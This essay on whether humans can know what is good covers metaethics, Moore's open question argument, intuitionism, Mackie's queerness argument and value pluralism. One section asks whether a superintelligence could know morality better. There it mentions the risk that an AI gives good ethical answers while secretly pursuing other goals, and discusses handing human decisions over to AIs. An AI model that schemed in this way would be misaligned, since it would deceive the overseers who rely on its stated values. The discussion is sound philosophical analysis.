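# Can humans know what is good, and could a superintelligence know it better?

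## What it would take to know what is good

Moral epistemology is the branch of philosophy that asks whether people can know what is good or right, and how. Hardly anyone now doubts that slavery is wrong, and most people would say they know it. Yet for most of recorded history, educated people kept slaves, traded them and wrote defences of slavery, and many felt just as sure that it was acceptable. So if the modern belief is knowledge, something other than confidence must make it so.

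### Belief, truth and justification

On the traditional account, a person knows something when she believes it, it is true, and she has a justification for believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* adopts roughly this account for moral matters. Someone who has never formed a view about slavery does not know that it is wrong, because she does not believe it. Nor does someone who decided that slavery is wrong by flipping a coin, because her belief, though presumably true, is unjustified.

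Most philosophers think the account of knowledge as justified true belief is missing something. A person who glances at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time has a true belief and a decent reason for it, but still does not know the time. The most recent survey of the profession listed by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, took place in late 2020. In its *Survey Results*, only 23.6% of the 1,025 philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned towards "justified true belief" as the analysis of knowledge. Another 32.2% preferred some other analysis, and 30.6% thought that knowledge has none.

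Someone who reads the correct time off a stopped clock doesn't know the time, because a stopped clock is a bad way to find it out. Philosophers call a process reliable when it tends to yield true beliefs. Eyesight in good light, for example, is reliable about where the furniture is. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. Theirs was the most popular theory of justification in the survey, with 33.6% of 950 answers.

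The belief that slavery is wrong looks less secure when we ask whether people formed it reliably. Most people today picked it up from parents, teachers and neighbours, and a planter's son in South Carolina in 1800 picked up the opposite belief in the same way. If the process is absorbing the moral views around you, it led people today to the truth and the planter's son away from it, and neither could have told from their own experience which had happened to them. People today have also heard arguments and read the testimony of people who were enslaved, which is probably a better process, but it is hard to show that it is better. An engineer can check a suspect thermometer against an accurate one. To check whether a way of forming moral beliefs gets things right, somebody would have to say which moral beliefs are right, which is the point in dispute.

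The requirement of belief also raises a problem for moral knowledge. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, noticed that morals move people to act, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy builds an argument on his observation. Moral knowledge requires that some moral judgements be beliefs. But moral judgements by themselves always give a person some motivation, while beliefs by themselves never do. For example, believing that there is food on the table doesn't move a person to eat unless they also want to eat. If these premises are true, moral judgements are not beliefs, and moral knowledge is impossible.

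The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep moral knowledge has to reject a premise. They usually reject the claim that moral judgement always motivates. Thomas Jefferson condemned slavery in writing but owned slaves until he died. His case doesn't refute the claim, which requires only some motivation, and money or comfort may have outweighed his. The argument is still inconclusive because philosophers are almost evenly split on this claim, with 41.0% leaning towards the view that motivation is built into moral judgement and 39.3% towards the view that it is not.

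### What there might be to know

Whether anyone can know that slavery is wrong also depends on what sort of fact, if any, its wrongness is. Metaethics is the part of philosophy that studies this question, and its main positions give "moral knowledge" quite different meanings.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes towards them. On this view, slavery would still be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Naturalist realists add that moral facts belong to the natural world that science studies. The wrongness of slavery might consist in what it does to human lives, in which case people can learn that it is wrong much as they learn that lead is poisonous, by observation and inference. Non-naturalist realists think that moral facts are a separate kind of fact and do not consist in natural facts. Knowing them therefore takes more than observation,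 and most non-naturalists appeal to reflection or intuition, often comparing moral knowledge to mathematical knowledge.

On a stance-dependent view, moral truths depend on the attitudes of some person or group, or on what they would accept after reflection. Constructivism, the best-known family of such views, holds roughly that moral truths are whatever would come out of a suitable procedure of reasoning or agreement. To know that slavery is wrong is then to know that no such procedure, properly carried out, would permit it. Cultural relativism is a cruder view, on which moral truth depends on a society's standards. In its simplest form it awkwardly implies that an abolitionist in a slave-owning society was mistaken, though more careful versions leave room for criticising one's own culture. The philosopher G. E. Moore found another difficulty. If a slave-owning planter and a foreign abolitionist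 are each describing their own society's standards, both may be right and they are not disagreeing, though they plainly were.

Expressivists deny that moral claims describe anything. Someone who calls slavery wrong expresses an attitude against it, or a commitment to oppose it. Taken strictly, this view rules out moral knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two as incompatible. Expressivists can reply that, on a deflationary account of truth, saying it is true that slavery is wrong adds nothing to saying slavery is wrong, so they can speak of true moral beliefs as readily as anyone. They can also explain why some attitudes have better support than others, but they give up the idea that a justified attitude represents a moral reality.

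Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims are meant to state facts, but they think there are no moral facts. On their view, "slavery is wrong" is false, and so is "slavery is morally acceptable". People can still know what slavery did to its victims, but on this view they cannot know that it was wrong.

The survey asked a broad question and a detailed one about these positions. Of the 1,719 philosophers who answered the broad question, 62.1% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26.1% towards anti-realism. The 1,024 who answered the detailed question were more divided.

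| Position | Accept or lean towards it | Choose it and no other |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 31.6% | 28.1% |
| Non-naturalism | 26.6% | 24.2% |
| Constructivism | 20.8% | 17.7% |
| Expressivism | 10.6% | 8.2% |
| Error theory | 5.3% | 3.9% |

Another 17.9% gave some other answer, and respondents could endorse more than one option. The two realist positions add up to at most 58.2%, slightly less than the 62.1% who called themselves realists. This may be entirely because fewer people answered the detailed question, but some constructivists probably also consider themselves realists, since the term is broad enough to include them.

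The majority view that there are moral truths should carry some weight, but not a great deal. The 1,785 respondents were about 23% of the philosophers invited, more than half of them worked in the United States, and the survey left out questions from non-Western traditions. Respondents also agreed very little about what the moral truths are. Virtue ethics, which starts from good character, drew 37.0%; deontology, which starts from duties and rights, drew 32.1%; and consequentialism, on which only outcomes count, drew 30.6%.

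Yet the same profession is much less divided on some particular questions. Of those who answered, 75.1% thought capital punishment impermissible and 81.7% thought first-trimester abortion permissible in ordinary circumstances. Shared politics could explain that, or people may be better at judging cases than at building theories. If so, we don't need a complete moral theory to justify the belief that slavery is wrong.

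A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) lists the dispute between realism and anti-realism among those that have run for millennia and will never produce a "pile of truths". It adds that supposedly refuted theories keep coming back. Some sceptics go further and argue that moral disputes are so hard to resolve because there is nothing to be right about.

The argument from moral disagreement is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how weak the rival explanations are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several: people may disagree about morality because they disagree about religion, psychology or economics, because interest or fear distorts their judgement, or because the moral facts are very complicated. Slavery fits the first two explanations rather well, since its defenders relied on false claims about the people they enslaved and had a great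 deal of money at stake. Long disagreement shows that moral knowledge is hard to get, but it takes further argument to show that nobody has any.

### The case against human moral knowledge

The further argument comes from several directions, and its parts are usually met separately. Put together, they run like this:

1. Goodness is irreducible: nobody can define it in, or identify it with, anything described in non-moral terms.
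2. There are several basic values and no common scale on which to weigh them.
3. Every moral theory is incomplete: it leaves some question in its own language unsettled.
4. Human moral judgement is biased. People change their verdicts, for instance, when only the wording of a case has changed.
5. Natural selection shaped human moral beliefs without regard to moral truth.

Therefore, humans lack moral knowledge.

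The conclusion does not follow from the premises as they stand. Premises 4 and 5 are about reliability, so the argument also needs a premise that a belief is not knowledge if an unreliable process produced it. With that addition, premises 4 and 5 are a serious threat, because they could rule out even a true belief as knowledge. The evolutionary premise applies most widely, since it threatens all moral beliefs at once, including the one about slavery.

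The other three premises need different, weaker links. If goodness is irreducible, people cannot work out what is good from non-moral facts and definitions alone, but they might know it in some other way, as non-naturalists believe they do. If liberty and security have no common scale, some hard choices between them may have no best answer, but whether to allow slavery is not one of those choices. A theory that leaves one question open may still settle others. So even if premises 2 and 3 are true, they seem to rule out some moral knowledge in hard cases and leave a good deal in clear ones.

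The premises also do not affect every metaethical position equally. A naturalist realist rejects the first outright. A constructivist can accept the fifth without much worry. If moral truth depends on human attitudes, and evolution helped form those attitudes, then evolution helped shape both moral truths and moral beliefs, and it would be less surprising if the two matched. A sceptic who wants to defend all the premises has to answer several opponents who hold different positions.

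### Two opposite lessons for AI

Writers on artificial intelligence have drawn opposing conclusions from parts of this list. Some conclude that moral questions need a better reasoner than a human being. Others conclude that no machine could answer them or, in the strongest version, that no reasoner of any kind could.

The better reasoner people have in mind is usually a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that people could, at least in principle, create AI systems able to answer the major moral questions correctly. (Forethought, the research organisation where he was a visiting scholar, identifies the pseudonymous writer as Matthew Adelstein.) Even if AIs don't find the right answers, he thinks they will probably come closer than humans do. Human intuition goes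 wrong in familiar ways, such as neglecting the size of a problem when it is too large to picture, and he expects a superintelligence to be free of the standard biases. He grants that the proposal's main weakness is that reasoning may only make a set of beliefs more coherent, so a thinker with the wrong starting assumptions could reason flawlessly and still be wrong.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) also argues from history in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. Humans have a long record of oppression, needless war and official torture, so he finds it very suspicious to suppose that ours is the first society to have avoided massive moral error. He concludes that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that revise their values through reflection.

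This is a fair inference, but it is hard to reconcile with full scepticism. To count slavery as an error, people must know, or at least have good reason to believe, that it was wrong. If humans had no moral knowledge, the historical record would show only that moral views changed, and nobody could cite it as evidence that humans need help. The argument for a better reasoner therefore requires a milder conclusion than the sceptic's, namely that humans have some moral knowledge, but it is patchy and can be improved.

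The pessimistic lesson depends on the third premise. The philosopher Elad Uzan argues for it in "The incompleteness of ethics", an essay for the magazine Aeon which (Roughly) Daily's *This incompleteness is all we have* quotes at length. In his account, ethical theories, like physical ones, start from a few basic claims, such as that one should maximise wellbeing, and derive the rest. An AI could be very good at deriving claims in this way. But the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system powerful enough to describe arithmetic is incomplete, and Uzan thinks this limit has deep consequences for ethics and for which ethical questions machines can settle.

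In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the halting problem, Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. He argues that machines that infer their moral principles from the bottom up cannot replicate human-like moral reasoning.

Both arguments set limits on machines, but what they imply about people is less clear. If human moral reasoning is a kind of computation, the same limits apply to it. If it is not, the theorems can't be used to show that humans lack moral knowledge. The limits cover every reasoner only in the first case, and even then a proponent would still have to show that anybody needs answers to the questions left open.

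Much of the disagreement is about whether the obstacles to knowing what is good lie in human beings or in value itself. Bias and evolutionary history are facts about human beings, and a different kind of mind might escape them. Irreducibility, the lack of a common scale and incompleteness would be facts about value or theories of it, so more intelligence would not remove them. AI systems might not escape the human obstacles either, because people build them from human material. Uzan warns that AI may carry forward the biases and blind spots of human judgement. Bentham's Bulldog also expects systems trained on human data to pick up many human intuitions, but he considers this an advantage, since a machine that had never felt pain might otherwise fail to see what is bad about it.

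The answer matters for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act on the values they ought to have. The technical part of alignment is how to give a system any chosen values, and the normative part is which values to choose. How much humans know about morality directly affects the normative part. If a superintelligence could know the good better than people do, people might leave some of the choosing to it. They would first need to make progress on the technical part, since a system can give excellent answers about ethics while pursuing something else. Bentham's Bulldog, who is as keen as anyone on handing over, would wait for strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming.

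## Whether goodness can be defined, and what follows if it cannot

The case against moral knowledge starts with the claim that goodness is irreducible, but G. E. Moore, who made that claim famous, was not a sceptic. He argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that nobody can define goodness, yet in the last chapter he said which things are good and ranked personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty highest. A sceptic who uses Moore's premise therefore has to show that Moore was wrong about what follows from it.

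### The open question argument

Suppose someone proposes that "good" simply means "pleasant". Moore's test of such proposals, from the book's first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, goes roughly like this:

1. If "good" means "pleasant", then to ask "this is pleasant, but is it good?" is only to ask "this is pleasant, but is it pleasant?"
2. Nobody who understands "this is pleasant, but is it pleasant?" can doubt the answer. The question is closed.
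3. People can understand "this is pleasant, but is it good?" perfectly well and still doubt the answer. The question is open.
4. So these are different questions, and "good" does not mean "pleasant".

If a prison guard enjoys humiliating a prisoner, everyone can agree that he enjoys it and still argue about whether his enjoyment is good, and that argument is not about what a word means. Some philosophers think any pleasure is good as far as it goes, and that only the prisoner's suffering makes the scene bad. Others think the guard's pleasure makes the scene worse.

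Moore also rejected a subtler definition, on which "good" means "what we desire to desire". This definition has some appeal, because it makes a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't right to say that smoking is not good. But we can also ask whether it is good to desire to desire something. If the definition were correct, we would be asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it, and nobody who wonders whether a thing is good is thinking of anything that complicated.

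G. E. Moore concluded that "good" is a simple notion, like "yellow". We can define a horse by listing its parts and how they fit together, but not a simple notion, which has no parts to list. A physicist can say which light waves go with yellow, but people knew yellow long before they knew about light waves, and learning the physics would not show someone who had never seen yellow what it looks like.

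Moore thought that people could say which things are good even though "good" cannot be defined. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, held that the greatest happiness is the proper end of human action, and Moore allows in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* that this may be true. He objected that Bentham seemed to derive it from a definition of "right". If the meaning of the word settles the matter, nobody needs to give a reason, and anyone who disagrees must be confused.

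The test deals with only one definition at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) gives the natural reply that the general conclusion becomes more persuasive as more definitions fail, especially if they all seem to fail for the same reason. A harder objection to answer is that step 3 assumes what Moore wants to prove. Someone who believes that "good" means "pleasant" will say that the question is closed, and that people who think it is open have misunderstood the word.

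A definition of "good" could be correct even if it seems an open question whether the things that fit it are good. Some correct analyses of concepts teach people something, which is puzzling because a correct analysis has the same content as the concept, so stating it should teach nobody anything. Philosophers call this the paradox of analysis. Most children, for example, can tell a circle from an oval before they learn that all the points on a circle are equally far from its centre. They use the concept without fully seeing what is in it, and adults might be using "good" in the same way.

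Moore's defenders answer that a child stops doubting the definition of a circle once she grasps it, because she sees that nothing else could count as a circle. But people who become convinced that only pleasure is good still think they have reached a view about what is good, which someone else could dispute, rather than just explained what the word means.

This reply works well against short definitions, but less well against the kind Jackson and Pettit describe in *Moral Functionalism*. On their view, moral terms get their meanings from their roles in folk morality, the network of ordinary beliefs about which acts are wrong, how moral ideas relate to one another and how moral judgements bear on action. "Right" applies to whatever has the property that fills its place in the network. A definition spread over so many beliefs could be true without ever becoming obvious. McPherson, in *Semantic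 Challenges to Normative Realism*, points out that if moral terms work this way, the fact that Moore's questions seem open is very modest evidence against a definition. He also notes that philosophers have produced strikingly few convincing and informative analyses of any important concept, in ethics or elsewhere. So Moore's argument probably defeats definitions of "good" as "pleasant" or "what we desire to desire", but it does not rule out a definition too complicated for anyone to recognise.

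### Water and Moral Twin Earth

In 1700 nobody knew what water was made of. If anyone had been able to ask "Is water H2O?", a person could have understood the question without knowing that the answer was yes. "Water" and "H2O" are different concepts, and a child can have one without the other, but they refer to the same substance.

Since the 1970s many naturalists have said the same about goodness. They agree with Moore that the concept of goodness is distinct from every natural concept, but deny that the property of goodness has to be distinct from every natural property. If they are right, irreducibility is false even though no definition of "good" will pass Moore's test.

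They could also explain how people know what is good. Richard Boyd, one of the leading naturalists, proposed that a word refers to whatever property causes people, over time, to apply it to roughly the right things, as H2O does for "water". He suggested that "good" refers to a cluster of things that meet human needs, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life. If that is what goodness is, people are in causal contact with it every day and can learn about it much as they learn about nutrition.

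Derek Parfit thought the comparison with water was mistaken. "Water" means something like "whatever stuff explains how lakes and rivers behave", which leaves a blank for chemists to fill in. He could find no such blank in "good". Boyd would presumably say there is one, so it helps to have a case where the two words work differently.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons built one by adapting Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. Putnam imagined a planet just like ours except that a different chemical, XYZ, fills its lakes and taps. If a visitor from Earth says "my glass is full of water" and her twin says "no, it isn't", they don't really disagree, because she is talking about H2O and her twin is talking about XYZ.

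People on Earth and Moral Twin Earth use the word "good" in the same way, to decide what to do and to criticise one another. But on Earth, let us suppose, the property that regulates their use of the word is producing the most happiness, while on Moral Twin Earth it is producing the most happiness without breaking certain absolute rules, such as keeping promises. If someone breaks a promise and this makes everybody happier, the Earthling calls the act good and the twin says it is not good.

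If "good" worked as Boyd thought, the speakers on the two planets would mean different things by it and so would not disagree, like the two people with the glass. Most readers feel that the speakers do disagree, so Horgan and Timmons conclude that "good" does not get its reference the way "water" does. McPherson shows how Horgan and Timmons use the same kind of argument against Jackson and Pettit, by imagining that the network of moral beliefs picks out slightly different properties on the two planets.

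Some naturalists reply that the two speakers do not disagree about any moral fact, and try to explain away the feeling that they do. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* argues that this fails. David Merli asked readers to imagine the people of both planets at the end of moral enquiry, each side with objections to the other's theory that it considers decisive, and neither able to persuade the other. He thought we might then doubt that they are talking about the same subject. But they would presumably also disagree about what counts as properly conducted enquiry, and that looks like another real disagreement.

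A better reply is that the speakers mean different things by "good" but still disagree about what to do. I think many naturalists would agree.

A naturalist can reply that people who agree on every fact can still disagree about what to do, as two generals might disagree about whether to attack. But that disagreement may be the part of ethics that mattered, and the naturalist has not said what would make either side right. A naturalist could also argue, as Elliott and Isserow do in *Moral Kombat*, that disagreement between communities creates no special difficulty for views that define moral terms in natural ones.

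*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, extends the point about action with the example of a visitor to Moral Twin Earth. She knows everything about what is good and everything about what is "good" in the twins' sense, but she still has to decide which of the two to act on. That question stays open even if each planet's word refers to a perfectly natural property.

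Horgan and Timmons, like Moore, can only test one theory at a time, so none of this proves that goodness is irreducible. But irreducibility is plausible enough that we need to know what would follow from it.

### From "is" to "ought"

People often confuse Moore's argument with an older one by David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume remarked that writers on morality begin with claims about what is the case and then, without explanation, move to claims about what ought to be the case. He asked how they got from one to the other.

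"This lie would hurt her" implies "you ought not to tell it" only if we add a premise such as "you ought not to hurt people." That premise is itself a moral claim, and anyone who tries to derive it from facts about pain will need another moral premise. Logicians know some trick exceptions. For example, "tea is popular in England" entails "either tea is popular in England or everyone ought to own a cat," but this gives nobody a reason to get a cat.

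Hume's point about inference is connected to Moore's point about what goodness is, because a definition of "good" would close Hume's gap. If "good" meant "pleasant", then "this is pleasant" would entail "this is good". But the gap can remain even if Moore is wrong. To deduce "this glass contains water" from "this glass contains H2O", we need the further premise that water is H2O, which chemists found by experiment. If goodness is a natural property in the same way, somebody has to discover which one, and it is hard to see how to do that without relying on some judgements about what is good.

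Moore thought some moral terms could be defined. In *Principia Ethica* he defined what a person ought to do as whatever would produce the most good. He gave up this definition after Bertrand Russell pointed out that it fails Moore's own test, since "you ought to do what produces the most good" means more than "what produces the most good produces the most good".

If goodness is irreducible, no set of non-moral facts is enough to establish a moral conclusion. A superintelligence that knew every such fact about pain, economics and the brain would still need at least one moral premise, as we do.

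### Starting from intuition

Philosophers give different accounts of where the moral premise could come from. Some think moral beliefs can support one another, with none serving as the foundation for the rest. Intuitionists think people know some moral truths without inferring them from anything else.

Moore said that we know what is good in itself by intuition, but he meant only that we do not infer it, and he denied that intuition is infallible. To focus intuition on whether something is good in itself, he proposed imagining a universe that contains only that thing and asking whether it would be good for that universe to exist.

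W. D. Ross, writing in 1930, thought that people with mature minds can see certain general duties to be self-evident, as they can see the truth of an axiom in geometry. We should keep promises, for instance, and avoid harming others. He claimed much less for judgements about particular cases. If I have promised to meet a friend and pass an injured stranger on the way, I can know that both the promise and the injury count, but which counts for more is a matter of judgement and usually falls short of knowledge. (Ross had several basic duties and no formula for weighing them, a difficulty for any pluralist about values.)

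Calling a principle self-evident doesn't make it true, and people have called all sorts of things self-evident. Henry Sidgwick, whom Moore credited with recognising that "good" is indefinable, therefore wanted such principles to be clear, consistent with each other, and agreed on by experts. He thought the rules of common-sense morality failed these tests and only a few abstract principles passed, such as the principle that what is right for one person is right for anyone in exactly similar circumstances.

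Michael Huemer defends a less demanding version in *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005). He takes an intuition to be how something seems to a person when she thinks about it, before she reasons her way to a view. He holds that if something seems true to you, you have at least some justification for believing it, unless you have grounds for doubt. We already treat eyesight and memory this way. Someone who refused to trust any appearance until she had checked it could never begin checking, because every check relies on other appearances.

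Huemer's principle also gives the planter's son some justification for believing that slavery is acceptable, because it seemed so to him, at least until he hears from the people his father enslaved. The principle therefore explains how moral enquiry can begin, but it doesn't show that the starting points are reliable, which is what the sceptic doubts. Evidence that intuitions shift with the wording of a case, or that evolution shaped them for other purposes, would count as grounds for doubt under Huemer's own principle.

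### Mackie's objection

The philosopher J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, agreed with intuitionists about what moral knowledge would require, but he thought this was a good reason not to believe in it. The lecture notes *Mackie's Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018) compare his argument with the case against phlogiston. Chemists once believed that everything flammable contained phlogiston, which was released by burning. Nothing fits that description, so phlogiston doesn't exist. Mackie argued similarly that moral values would have to be objectively prescriptive, with a demand to act somehow built into them, and that because nothing in the world is like that, there are no moral values.

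Mackie gave two kinds of reasons for the second step. Objective values would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe" (he called them queer, in the old sense of "strange"), and people would need a special faculty to detect them. On his blog, the philosopher Glenn Peoples quotes Mackie's list of the ordinary ways of knowing, which includes sensory perception, introspection, testing explanatory hypotheses, inference and conceptual analysis. Mackie thought none of them, even in combination, would reveal an objective demand.

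The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* notes that these arguments are not independent, since we would need a strange faculty only if the values were strange. One can therefore resist Mackie by denying that moral facts must motivate whoever recognises them. Intuitionists can also deny that they need an extra faculty, because they use the ordinary capacity to understand a claim and think about it. Moore explicitly rejected any "supersensible reality" for intuition to perceive.

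A harder question is how we could know moral facts if non-naturalism is true. When a woman believes that there is a chair in front of her, the chair helps to cause her belief, because light bounces off it into her eyes. But non-naturalists usually hold that moral facts have no effects on anything, including brains. On this view, the wrongness of slavery never caused anyone to believe that slavery is wrong. If people are right about slavery, that begins to look like luck, as when someone reads the correct time from a stopped clock. McPherson calls the task of explaining how our use of a concept gives us knowledge the problem of epistemic access, and observes that Moore had little to say about it.

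If one act is wrong and another is not, they must also differ in some non-moral way. Horgan and Timmons (1992) argue in *Troubles on moral twin earth* that this kind of dependence should have an explanation. They think philosophers can explain how minds depend on bodies, and they press moral realists to do the same for morality. A non-naturalist who replies that the dependence is a basic fact has not explained it.

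### Numbers and reasons

The usual defence is that other things few people want to give up look as strange as moral values by Mackie's standards. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) lists some of these "companions in guilt", including number, necessity and causation.

Mathematics is the usual counterexample to the argument that people cannot know about anything causally inert. Nobody has ever perceived the number seven, and it has never caused anything, yet people know that it is prime. If the argument were sound, people could not know any arithmetic, so it is much more likely that something is wrong with the argument. Moore also compared goodness to numbers, saying that both have being but do not exist.

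This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that causal inertness settles the matter. It is much weaker as a reason to think that people know moral facts, because mathematicians have several things that moral philosophers lack:

- They can check one another's proofs and usually agree on the result, whereas moral philosophers still disagree about the basic theories.
- Scientists and engineers rely on mathematics all the time, and a bridge may fall down if the sums are wrong. It is hard to think of a bridge that would fall down because its builders had the wrong theory of value.
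- They may not need to find the one true theory. Euclid's geometry describes flat surfaces and other geometries describe curved ones, so a mathematician can accept them all. Some philosophers extend this to every consistent mathematical theory, which would make mathematical truth hard to miss.

The last difference seems the most serious. A defender of slavery could have had a consistent moral theory. But a judge in 1850 with a runaway slave in his courtroom could not just say that slavery was wrong in one system and permissible in another, because he had to send the man back or let him go. Philosophers also still argue about how anyone knows about numbers, so the comparison partly replaces one unsolved problem with another.

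Norms of reasoning are a closer match to moral claims. "You ought to believe what the evidence supports" is also a claim about what people ought to do, and we cannot observe its truth either. Mackie concluded that we have good reason to doubt that objective values exist. If he meant that everyone who understands his argument ought to doubt them, whatever they want, he was relying on something that looks a lot like an objective demand.

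A sceptic can answer that reasons for belief are less demanding than moral ones. Perhaps "you ought to follow the evidence" only means that following it is a good way to get true beliefs, which is advice for people who want them. But "you ought not to keep slaves" applies even to people who don't want to be good. We can also check some methods of reasoning by their results. If a gambler bets on black because he thinks it is due after a run of red, we can count his wins and losses and see that he does no better than chance. So even if there are irreducible facts about what to believe, it doesn't follow that people are any good at detecting irreducible facts about what to do.

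### Whether an irreducible good could be known

Goodness could still be knowable even if it cannot be defined. Moore thought that yellow and pleasure were indefinable too, yet people know when they see yellow or feel pleased. Every chain of definitions has to end in undefined terms, so people would know nothing if they could know only what they could define.

To conclude that people cannot know what is good, the sceptic must also assume that people can know only what they can derive from non-moral facts or what has causal effects on them. As a general rule, this assumption would threaten our knowledge of arithmetic and perhaps the sceptic's own claims about what we have reason to believe. If the sceptic applies it only to morality, it needs a separate defence. The most promising defence is that moral intuitions come from sources that have nothing to do with moral truth. That is an argument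 about human psychology and evolution, and it could succeed even if goodness were reducible.

Moore's comparison of goodness to yellow is imperfect, though, because we can explain how eyes respond to light. Non-naturalists have no similar account of how people recognise goodness, while Boyd's naturalism at least offers one. If Boyd is right, goodness is not irreducible, so one of the sceptic's premises is false. The belief that slavery is wrong may still be knowledge if Moore is right, but those who defend it as knowledge would need to explain why intuition is a reliable guide to whether slavery is wrong.

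## Many values without a common scale

Someone who can recognise good things may still be unable to tell which of two is better. Value pluralism, the claim that there are several basic values that don't all reduce to one, makes this problem look permanent. If pleasure were the only good, a person choosing between two lives would only have to find out which contained more pleasure. But if friendship and knowledge also matter for their own sake, she has to weigh them against pleasure and against each other, and it isn't obvious that there is a right way to do so.

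Pluralists think that values do not reduce to one another. Moore thought that goodness does not reduce to anything non-moral, and a person can hold either view without the other. Henry Sidgwick thought that the basic moral notion was indefinable but that pleasure was the only thing good in itself. Richard Boyd, who identified goodness with a cluster of human goods, accepted several values but rejected Moore's claim.

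### Ross and Berlin

W. D. Ross argued for pluralism about duties with an example. Suppose keeping a promise would do 1,000 units of good for one person, and breaking it would do 1,001 units for someone else. If producing good were all that mattered, we would have a duty to break the promise. Ross thought we have no such duty, and concluded that promises count for something apart from the good they do. Utilitarians usually reply that broken promises damage trust, but Ross meant the totals to include every effect. Utilitarians can still say that our intuitions were formed in a world where broken promises do damage trust, and that we can't simply set those intuitions aside when we consider his example.

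Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, applied pluralism to politics in his lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958). He thought liberty and equality are both real values, and that no society can have as much of both as it wants. A government that wanted every child to have the same start in life would have to stop parents from spending their own money on their children's schooling. Berlin thought something valuable is lost in such a conflict even when the government chooses rightly.

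This sense of loss is some evidence that more than one thing matters, but it doesn't show that the options can't be ranked. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* points out, someone who takes two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate may miss the chocolate, even if she clearly prefers the vanilla. A choice can also be terrible when only one value is at stake. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother in a Nazi camp must choose which of her two children will live, and the value at stake is the same for each child.

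### No common unit and no ranking

Two values are incommensurable when no common unit measures both. Two options are incomparable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. (Philosophers do not agree on these words, and the encyclopedia uses "incommensurable" for the second idea.)

Options can be comparable even when the values at stake are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures them. The philosopher Ruth Chang points out in *Hard Choices* that no unit measures how much a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each add to a person's wellbeing, yet the achievement obviously adds more. Ross also ranked virtue above pleasure without a unit, since he thought that no amount of pleasure could match even the smallest amount of virtue.

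Incomparability might also arise with only one value. John Stuart Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. If he was right, two pleasures could be hard to rank even for someone who cared only about pleasure.

### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument that some options are incomparable uses a choice of careers from Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose that a woman could become a lawyer or a clarinettist. Law would pay her 80,000 a year and music 40,000, but she would find music much more satisfying. She thinks hard about it and judges that neither career is better. To find out whether they are equally good, we can offer her a slightly better law career:

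1. Law at 80,000 is neither better nor worse than music.
2. Law at 81,000 is better than law at 80,000.
3. Law at 81,000 is still not better than music.
4. If law at 80,000 and music were equally good, anything better than the one would be better than the other.
5. So they are not equally good.

If two bags of flour balance exactly on a pair of scales, adding a spoonful to one will tip the scales. The careers are different, because an extra 1,000 a year improves one of them but doesn't settle which is better.

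The argument can be stated more exactly. Write *x* ≿ *y* for "*x* is at least as good as *y*". A complete ordering meets two conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any *x* and *y*, either *x* ≿ *y* or *y* ≿ *x*, or both.
- **Transitivity:** if *x* ≿ *y* and *y* ≿ *z*, then *x* ≿ *z*.

One option is better than another when ≿ holds only in its favour, and the two are equally good when ≿ holds both ways. Call the careers *L* (law at 80,000), *L+* (law at 81,000) and *M* (music). If completeness held, *L* ≿ *M* and *M* ≿ *L* would both be true, since neither is better. But *L+* is better than *L*, so by transitivity it would also be better than *M*, and the woman judges that it is not. If her judgements are correct, neither *L* ≿ *M* nor *M* ≿ *L* is true, and completeness fails. Someone could give up transitivity instead, but then *L+* would be better than *L*, *L* as good as *M*, and *M* at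 least as good as *L+*, making the ranking circular.

Exchange rates make a ranking with gaps of this kind easier to picture. Suppose each 1,000 of pay counts for one point, and law scores 2 for satisfaction and music 10. Suppose also that a point of satisfaction is worth between 4 and 6 points of pay, and that no single rate in that range is the right one.

| Value of a point of satisfaction | Law at 80,000 | Law at 81,000 | Music at 40,000 |
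|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88 | 89 | 80 |
| 5 | 90 | 91 | 90 |
| 6 | 92 | 93 | 100 |

If an option has to win at every rate to count as better, these numbers match the woman's judgements. Law at 81,000 always beats law at 80,000, but it beats music only at some rates. A big enough pay rise would still make law better than music, since law at 89,000 wins at every rate from 4 to 6.

A ranking with gaps can still settle many comparisons. We don't need an exact exchange rate between a planter's profits and the freedom of the people he enslaved, because their freedom outweighs his profits at any reasonable rate. A sceptic can fairly ask how we know which rates are reasonable, since that is a moral question. But this is part of the general question of how people know any moral truth, and the lack of a common scale doesn't make it harder to answer.

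### Why neither career seems better

The simplest explanation is ignorance. Suppose you lift two suitcases and can't tell which is heavier. You probably still couldn't tell if someone slipped a coin into one of them, but that doesn't make their weights incomparable. Likewise, the woman may have concluded that law isn't better when she just doesn't know whether it is. People choosing careers know very little about how their lives will go, so ignorance probably explains most of the hard choices they face.

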